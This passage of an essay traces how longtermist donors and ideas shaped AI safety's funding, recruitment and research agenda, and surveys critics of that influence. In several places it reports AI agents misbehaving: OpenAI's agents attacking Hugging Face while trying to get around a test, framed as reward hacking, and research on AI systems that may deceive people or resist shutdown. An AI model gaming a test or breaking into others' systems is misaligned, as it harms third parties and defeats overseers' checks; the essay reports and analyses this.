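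It is uncertain how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company, and one example it gives of what the Fund might do is help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its shares cannot be used for lobbying or political donations, which rules out one kind of safety work. At least one founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children, and charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also seeking donations from the staff.

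OpenAI's money will take longer to arrive. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. That is many times what longtermist donors have given to AI safety in total, but only part of it is for safety, and the Foundation also controls the company whose risks it would be paying to reduce. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public but does not plan to do so before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

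### Funding that follows share prices

In September 2026 Berger estimated that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies went public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) stresses that this is only a projection. The estimate covers donations to every cause, so safety might receive only a small part. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Stan warned that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

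The first week of trading showed how much these sums can change. The prices below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* and Mint, and the value of the founders' pledge is calculated from the $112 billion at the offer price.

| Anthropic's share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| $111.50 (opening, 19 November) | About $150 billion |
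| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | About $131 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion |
| $79.42 (low, 24 November) | About $107 billion |

The pledge's value fell by about $43 billion between the first price and the last, roughly forty times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety that year. A donor can limit this risk by selling early. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut, but these were a small part of their holdings.

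Whether the link is harmful depends on why the AI companies lose value. If AI progress stalls, the danger shrinks too, and a smaller safety budget may be enough. If progress speeds up, the danger and the donors' wealth would both rise, which makes the link a useful hedge. The harm comes when the companies lose value while the technology keeps advancing. Analysts already name cheaper models that anyone can download as a threat to Anthropic's prices. Such models could spread dangerous abilities more widely while reducing the wealth meant to pay for safety work.

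Existing grants are less exposed. Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook and his software company Asana, and in late 2025 the couple had about $21 billion left to give, counting his own fortune and their foundation. That could last two decades at $1 billion a year for AI, but giving to other causes will use up much of it sooner, and a general fall in technology shares would shrink it too.

A harder problem is that the new donors may be unwilling to fund work that threatens their wealth. MIRI, for example, calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, a policy that could wipe out much of its potential donors' wealth. Tuna and Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit, which removes the prospect of personal profit, but a conflict of interest remains because the charity's budget still grows when Anthropic does.

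## How longtermist ideas shaped recruitment and research

Besides money, creating the research field required persuading people to leave other careers and turning an argument about the far future into problems that a computer scientist could work on. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined how this happened in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

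### How the community recruits and persuades

Ahmed began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was arriving. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had often met members of this close-knit group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and that she expected the money to spread their ideas much further. Her team started with the people the FTX Future Fund was paying, then analysed four parts of the community's life. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists these as careers advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning the team observed how the group works in practice.

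Many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and a few had studied physics or philosophy. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said recruits would start with blogs and then read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Students formed campus groups and applied for fellowships and boot camps. People, some of them unpaid, posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work because they all thought the problem was urgent.

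Not everyone who joined accepted the longtermist argument, so the size of the community is a poor measure of how many longtermists were in it. Ahmed met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they just liked the community. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

Forecasts gave recruits a deadline. Ahmed wondered what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The question is harder for people who were certain than for those who had put the chance at 20 per cent.

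Ahmed was also sceptical about the research. People working on alignment told her team that they wanted to find out what humans value, build those values into AI systems and test the result in many situations. She thought they defined their goals so loosely that they could seldom point to a measurable gain in safety, whereas engineers can check whether a particular aircraft is safe to fly. She saw value in limited technical fixes, such as hidden marks that identify AI-written text, but doubted that such work needed a story about saving the future to justify it.

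Funders held prize competitions in which outsiders tried to change the funders' minds. In 2022 the Future Fund published its estimates and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved an estimate to a stated threshold.

| Proposition | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Loss of control causes existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

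If the probability of AGI rises steadily between the two dates, it is about 39 per cent by 2070, and the chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe is 0.39 × 0.15, or about 6 per cent. An entrant could win by persuading the Fund that this chance was closer to 3 or 14 per cent. The prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million, but FTX collapsed before the Fund paid any. Beckstead, who had run the Fund, added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries.

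The funders offered prizes to people who could prove them wrong, so they were open to some criticism. But entrants had to argue about when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was, and could not win by arguing that the funders should worry about something else.

Ahmed and her colleagues warned that such a close-knit community might come to think alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports their finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that safety researchers who worked outside universities escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. Agreement within the community is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had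 reached their views separately, though this doesn't show that the community's beliefs are false.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours, the largest careers organisation in effective altruism, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other fields. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI. Its chief executive wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030.

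80,000 Hours gave two further reasons in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025): people could still influence AGI before laws and norms became settled, and the organisation was well placed to help more of them do so. It has since softened the forecast from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

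80,000 Hours said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and still listed jobs unrelated to AI, but held them to a stricter standard. Engineered pandemics remained within its scope where AI made them more dangerous. According to a forum post, *80000 Hours Pivots to AI and How EA Should Handle Community*, about 80 per cent of new material would be about AGI. The post mainly criticised 80,000 Hours for not consulting the community first.

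Another critic thought 80,000 Hours had abandoned its central task of helping people compare causes and was treating that comparison as finished. Arden Koehler, replying for the organisation, said that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but a careers adviser that stops investigating the alternatives is less likely to notice if its choice was wrong.

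80,000 Hours said its values had not changed. It still wanted to do the most good over the long term, but it had revised its view of how soon AGI might come. Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept that reason just as easily.

The influence of 80,000 Hours is hard to measure. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* lists more than 10 million readers and more than 3,000 significant career plan changes. The organisation reported these changes itself, and they cover every cause, not only AI safety. Some of those people would also have changed their plans anyway. Even so, a few hundred recruits would have made a large difference to AI safety in its early years, when MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of only about $1 million.

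### Oxford, LessWrong and the fellowships

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought the argument into a leading university. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an independent researcher's database of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, begins with the institute's founding. The institute specialised in "macrostrategy", very broad philosophical reasoning about the risks facing humanity. A similar institute opened in the United States in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge. Bostrom was directing the Oxford institute when he published *Superintelligence*, which many student groups later read.

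Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum that was open to people with no university post. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes it as a primary hub for discussion of AI risk for more than a decade. Researchers also set up the Alignment Forum for technical work, saying their main reason was that powerful misaligned AIs might be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Newcomers to these sites therefore met the argument about catastrophe and the technical problems together.

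Training fellowships later gave people a more direct way into the field. Longterm Wiki reports that MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, takes more than 100 people a year and that 78 per cent of its former fellows work on alignment. Anthropic's own fellowship pays $2,100 a week, and the company has hired more than 40 per cent of its fellows full-time. These figures do not measure how many people the fellowships persuaded to work on safety, since most applicants presumably wanted to already. But people can apply because they want a job at Anthropic or find the problems interesting, without having read any moral philosophy.

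In 2024, as the AI safety field grew faster than ever, the two organisations that had done most to develop its founding ideas stopped their original work. The Oxford institute closed in April, and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

### From an argument to a research agenda

From 2013 MIRI tried to understand an idealised intelligent agent before anyone built one, using mathematics rather than experiments. Few machine-learning researchers could take part. That changed in 2016, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the paper as turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda with five problems:

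- Negative side effects: the system damages something that its goal leaves out.
- Reward hacking: the system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check everything the system does.
- Safe exploration: the system has to learn without trying anything disastrous.
- Distributional shift: the system meets conditions unlike those it trained on.

A researcher can work on any of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without caring about the far future. The paper describes its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real-world systems (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*), a description that does not mention extinction. Framing safety in these terms probably did more than any philosophical argument to open the field to people who were not longtermists.

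In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others trained systems on people's judgments of which of two results was better. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on this method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had moved beyond AI safety and become a standard way to make chatbots useful. Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, grew from about 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

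Some researchers continued to justify ordinary-looking projects by their effect on the far future. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued for building in safety early because first choices tend to last. They gave the example of the early Internet, where many protocols were designed without security in mind. They also proposed a questionnaire on how a piece of research reduces existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes a completed one, arguing that automated forecasts could help governments and companies make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so slow the use of AI in weapons.

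### Choices that follow from the argument

Four features of the agenda follow naturally from the longtermist argument, although longtermists are not the only people with reason to choose them.

MIRI's mathematical research depended more than any other programme on the choice to study systems that do not yet exist. In 2013, someone who discounted the future at 7 per cent a year and expected AGI in the 2060s would have had little reason to fund MIRI, though someone who expected AGI within twenty years might have funded it for the sake of people already alive.

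Research on scalable oversight is a less clear case. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which an AI answers a question and a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer. The human judge may not know enough to check the answer directly but can see whether it survives the challenge. Researchers can test such methods by "sandwiching", or choosing a task that the model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. For example, a person with no medical training might supervise a model's diagnoses while doctors check whether the supervision worked.

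Any company selling medical or legal advice from an AI now has a use for AI safety research. Hardly any company did in 2018, when language models could do very little. Concern about future systems probably brought the research forward by several years, which is a real achievement if those years turn out to matter. However, commercial interest has not made the research secure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on it, then disbanded the team ten months later.

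Longtermist ideas led researchers to put extinction and takeover before present harms. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which looks for safe ways to use systems that may be trying to deceive people. Someone worried mainly about harms that had already occurred would perhaps have started with software that rejects qualified job applicants or face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

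People don't have to be longtermists to fear an AI takeover, though, if they think it is likely enough. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Neel Nanda works on AI safety for the sake of people now alive. Specialists do not all agree that a takeover is the main danger. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* describes a researcher's interviews with 17 of them. Many held this view, but more opposed it than he had expected.

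**Forecasts of arrival dates.** Forecasting has long been a common feature of safety research, as *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted, and the prize competitions of 2022 and 2023 were partly about when AGI would arrive. Longtermists need these dates for planning. If AGI is five years away, a donor should probably not fund a research programme that will take twenty. But the date matters even more to someone who discounts the future or counts only living people. Forecasting dates is therefore the research choice that owes the least to longtermism, although longtermists paid for much of the work. Their influence is clearer in their requests for forecasts of *existential* catastrophe rather than, say, the number of deaths.

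Forethought studies potentially irreversible outcomes, such as a small group using AI to seize power or one country shutting its rivals out of space. In one discussion, its researchers considered whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and how other countries might fight back by jamming signals or attacking launch sites. People who care only about the present also have good reasons to fear a coup, or a weapon in orbit that upsets nuclear deterrence.

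People concerned mainly with those alive today have much less reason than longtermists to care whether a dictatorship lasts. A dictatorship of a hundred years and one of a million years would do them almost the same harm, since nearly everyone now alive would die before the shorter one ended. A longtermist would consider the second vastly worse because it lasts ten thousand times as long. Without longtermism, someone might well have studied coups, but probably would not have founded Formation Research, a small organisation that works specifically on the risk of lock-in.

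### What should count as AI safety

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think these choices have affected how the field defines itself. *What Is AI Safety?*, their paper, describes a "Catastrophic Conception", on which AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They find this conception in MIRI's explanation of its work, in the Alignment Forum's statement of purpose, and in an introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and who fears that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Other researchers define machine-learning safety more broadly but emphasize long-term and extreme risks.

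Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI, whatever the size of the harm. Bias, false information, loss of privacy and environmental damage would then count alongside terrorism and takeover. Many safety researchers would accept this definition, but in practice they often treat work on bias or privacy as part of another field.

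The field's boundary influences what researchers read, who works together, which projects get funded and whom politicians consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which definition would be most useful, not only how people use the term now. A good definition should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help to reduce harm.

Their case is strongest where the same methods serve both purposes. A model may discriminate or deceive people in ways that its answers do not reveal, and interpretability could help to detect either. Developers can also search training data for both hateful material and instructions for building weapons. A researcher who reads only about catastrophe may miss a technique invented to detect bias.

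A third definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft and estimates how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this excludes work that uses other methods, such as Bostrom's theory of what intelligent agents will want, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk and proposals to license powerful models. Their own definition excludes research on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve people's lives, unless the work also aims to reduce harm.

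The Safety Conception would not settle how to divide a budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits. A longtermist can agree and still argue that preventing extinction has by far the greatest merit because so many future lives depend on it. Critics would have to answer that argument however the field was defined. A broader definition would still help, because longtermists would have to defend their priorities openly instead of relying on a narrower definition to justify them.

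### A wider field

By 2025 many people with no connection to the original community were working on AI safety. Among the events recorded in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the share involving philosophical and strategic work fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while the share involving technical work rose to about 60 per cent. Governments' share of events rose from zero to 24 per cent, and companies' share reached 26 per cent, close to researchers' 29 per cent.

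These percentages depend on what one person chose to collect, and he searched recent years more thoroughly. Philosophical work's share fell from 67 to 6 per cent, but the work itself seems to have continued at least at its old pace while everything else grew. It accounts for six of the nine events in the first period and about five of the roughly 82 in the last, much shorter period.

Much of the growth came from small, specialised organisations. The database records 24 new ones in 2024 alone, including several that study interpretability and others that test AI systems' security. State institutes also changed their emphasis. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government can justify work on security and standards by its benefits to its own citizens, without mentioning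 the far future.

Some of the old problems have since appeared in real incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to get around a test, was a serious example of reward hacking, one of the five problems on the 2016 list. Anyone running such agents now has an immediate reason to want better control and oversight, even if they think talk of extinction is absurd.

The parts of the agenda closest to the original argument have not gained in the same way. A company will pay to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, and a government will pay to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Neither has much reason to ask who should control other star systems, or whether a political order might last a million years. Research on those questions will probably still depend on people who accept the longtermist case.

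## Critics of the field's longtermist origins

Longtermists helped decide which AI dangers researchers studied and governments heard about, and critics with very different views have attacked their influence. Researchers who study present harms argue that concern for future people draws attention away from those whom AI hurts now. Other critics trace the field's ideas to eugenics or accuse effective altruism of hiding its real aims, and officials in the Trump administration treat the movement as a threat to American AI. These criticisms concern the people who warn of the danger. To turn them into an argument against safety work, a critic also has to show that the danger is smaller than those people claim, or that one of the reasons for believing in it is unsound.

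### Present harms and future ones

AI ethics is the study of harms, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and false information, from systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that classified faces as male or female made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which also studies the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, according to Time.

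Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in 2022 that the ethics and safety communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) attributes the hostility mainly to real or imagined competition for attention and money. Complaints multiplied in 2023 after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. A *Nature* editorial asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He works mostly on safety himself and relied on his reading of the literature rather than a count. The imbalance may also arise because the side with more money and publicity has less reason to ask the other to step back.

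*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a December 2025 paper by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They then looked at who wrote papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

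They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. By a rough calculation from their figures, the share would have been about half if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the separation is large. But more than half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with a count that leaves these people out or assigns each of them to one field, which probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

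Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because so few people provide them. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, then randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels to see what chance would produce.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
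| Share that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs with a chain of five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows show only slightly more concentration than chance would produce. The last row is better evidence of a divide. None of these figures measures money or attention. The nearly equal numbers of papers suggest that ethics research is doing well at these conferences, but they cannot show how much more there would have been without safety research.

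Whether AI safety takes attention from AI ethics depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. If it is, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But publicity about extinction may make people worry about AI in general, and if total attention grows by more than safety's share of it, ethics gains too. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest the total can grow. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the open letters. In the other, an experiment, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety showed more support for tackling ethical problems. Häggström calls neither conclusive, and the first cannot separate the effect of the letters from everything else that happened in AI that year.

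Even if safety research draws some attention away from AI ethics, the danger of a catastrophe stays the same, so the charge is a reason to stop the research only if that danger is also negligible. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, makes that claim when she calls existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere, but he complains that ethicists rarely explain where the arguments for the danger fail. Thorstad, a philosopher, does explain this. Häggström then suggests psychological reasons for the ethicists' disbelief, such as a habit of opening talks with a dismissive remark about the *Terminator* films. He admits that this is speculation, and people's motives for doubting a danger do not show whether it is real.

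The two sides have a practical reason to cooperate. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users found ways to make it produce racist slurs and recipes for illegal drugs. Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, observed that AI companies did not know how to control their systems and that neither side would get what it wanted until the companies learned how. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that a model could pass only if it both resisted attempts to make it misbehave and treated different groups of people fairly.

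### Transhumanism and eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to building AGI at all. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* expands as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement. Singularitarians hope to bring about the Singularity, as Yudkowsky did when he was young. Cosmists look forward to spreading minds through space. The rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong.

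According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue in their 2024 paper that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They believe that tradition's racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

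Some of the evidence for this ancestry is biographical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second looks to new technology to improve people.

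The link between transhumanism and AI safety is closer. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute partly because he hoped to take people beyond their biological limits. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott quote a researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute who saw effective altruism as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The claim about ancestry therefore has support, though the evidence is stronger for the recent links than for the older one to eugenics.

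The field's origins don't determine whether its arguments are valid. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists still use because it works. Likewise, whether an AI system would resist attempts to switch it off has nothing to do with Huxley. An inherited prejudice could matter more in judgments about which futures are best. Someone who ranks a future full of vastly more intelligent beings above one full of ordinary people ought to explain why intelligence makes a life more valuable. But the first of the five premises, that future people count as much as present people, does not support ranking people by ancestry or ability.

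The charge does not apply to everyone in the field either. Globaia points out in notes on the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the paper describes, and that many people working on AI are unaware of the connection.

If Gebru and Torres are right, the danger from AI may be greater than most people think, because companies that use talk of safety to escape accountability are less likely to make their systems safe. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI. If everyone did so, no one would build an AGI that could take over. MIRI, which calls for a halt, supports a similar policy for very different reasons.

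Torres does not accept safety researchers as allies, even those who want to slow AI down. In Häggström's account, Torres expects them to join the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström sees some support for this suspicion, because the heads of the three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing, and because most safety researchers avoided talk of slowing down until about 2022. He still prefers an alliance of ethics and safety against the "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with as few restraints as possible. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of misleading readers by quoting Geoffrey Hinton's statement that the replacement of humanity by AI is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out his last 14 words, which acknowledged that both are happening now and need urgent attention.

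### Two messages for two audiences

MacAskill's book on longtermism surprised many people who thought effective altruism was about malaria nets. In *Selling longtermism* (Salon, 2022), Torres described the spread of longtermism as a campaign that began with "infiltrating governments", but conceded that longtermists did not, to Torres's knowledge, describe it that way.

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) offers more systematic evidence. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed the movement's public forums for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 documents, including forum posts, tax forms and old versions of websites. She concluded that the movement had used the same words for two projects from the start. In her account, it presented itself to the public and new recruits as an effort against global poverty,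 while its committed members concentrated on AI and existential risk.

| Principle | Meaning for the public | Meaning for committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Help people however far away they live | Help people however far in the future they live |
| Cause-neutrality | Give to malaria nets rather than the local animal shelter | Give to work on existential risk rather than malaria nets |
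| Taking unusual ideas seriously | Consider unglamorous problems such as diarrhoea | Consider longtermism |

Several of Gleiberman's examples are hard to dismiss. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk. Beckstead was already writing about existential risk in 2011, while presenting himself in the press as a campaigner against poverty. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer wrote that his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". In 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre for Effective Altruism whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The centre asked why she wanted to know, then stopped replying, and she eventually got the title deeds from the land registry.

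"Concealment" is too strong a word for most of what Gleiberman describes. She took her evidence from public sources, and she calls the longtermist agenda "hidden in plain sight". She accepts that effective altruists of every kind sincerely believe they are doing good. People who want to do the most good can disagree about whether bed nets or AI research achieves it, so a vague public definition may simply reflect that disagreement.

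Her approach makes such disagreement harder to see, because she identifies the movement's goals with those of its founders, funders and most engaged members, and treats those who think it is about poverty as marginal. AE Studio's later survey counts against her account, since the highly engaged effective altruists in it rated global health as more promising than AI risk.

Sebo (2024) suggests that a gap between aims and messages need not come from dishonesty. Philosophers call a moral theory esoteric if it advises people not to teach or follow it openly. Sebo thinks effective altruism is partly esoteric, because doing the most good requires people to use that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that reasonable people may disagree about how to apply the movement's ideas but should all share its basic goal of doing good more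 effectively. Both replies are sensible, but a donor who thought she was supporting a campaign against poverty could still feel misled.

The danger from an AI system does not depend on how researchers came to study it. But Gleiberman's findings are one more reason not to treat agreement within the movement as strong evidence, since the movement's introductory material led newcomers step by step towards AI.

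### Self-taught experts

A related complaint is that effective altruists set themselves up as authorities on subjects they had not studied. Taillandier and colleagues examined this in tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. For AI safety, they drew on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, transhumanism and the study of existential risk, and later added 15 more. One interviewee said of the movement's main advocates that "everybody is self-taught".

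Their clearest example is Karnofsky. When he first decided against recommending a grant to MIRI, he admitted that he knew very little about AI, and he gave weight to how few people who should know more than him endorsed MIRI's mission. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. The lack of recognised experts, which had made him cautious, became a reason to fund new ones.

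One interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about population ethics convinced him to work on it. His story supports the critics, because the value of future lives may make a problem important if it is real, but doesn't resolve a technical doubt about whether it is. Another interview weakens the critics' case. A computer science professor said that if he worked on AI safety, he would lose the funding that supported his students. The silence of established experts in those years was therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about.

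Limited expertise makes an estimate of the danger less reliable, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The complaint is also weaker now than in 2016, because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose credentials in AI are not in dispute, have given similar warnings.

Taillandier and colleagues found considerable doubt inside the movement. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between leaders who prioritised existential risk and the rest of the community. A fellow of Bostrom's institute hoped that the turn to the far future was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Such open disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single hidden programme.

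### The campaign against "doomers"

In 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant organisations with ties to effective altruism that were pushing for tougher AI regulation. Other officials made similar criticisms in September 2026, while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were warning about advanced AI and Trump was rejecting an international slowdown. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

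Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the White House accused the movement in a memo of putting "shrimp over families", presumably referring to its concern for farmed animals.

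Parts of the charge are accurate. A few donors pay for most AI safety work, and many effective altruists work at AI companies. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Voters and legislators have good reason to want to know who pays for the advice they receive.

Donors' motives do not change how risky AI is, just as a smoke alarm company's motives for funding a study of house fires do not change how often houses burn. If safety organisations depend on donors with an agenda, that is a reason to check their claims more carefully and to look for evidence that does not rely on their judgment. The attack on Hugging Face is one example of such evidence, since it happened regardless of who was funding safety research.

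The administration and Torres attack the movement for almost opposite reasons. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), published that same September, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and warns that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. The administration fears that the movement will hold AI companies back. Both can find examples to support their criticism, because effective altruists have helped to build AI companies and have also campaigned to regulate them.

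Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and reports that the anxiety seems to have grown instead. In a *Politico* poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, far too many for the worry to be confined to effective altruists.

However, the poll does not refute Sacks. If rich donors had paid for a campaign to frighten the public and it had worked, the poll would look much the same. One poll also cannot show that anxiety was growing. Nor can it show what caused the anxiety, since the heads of AI companies had also just given warnings. "Moderate risk" might mean 1 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another. Because most Americans have no special knowledge of AI, their answers are good evidence about the politics of regulation but very weak evidence about the danger.

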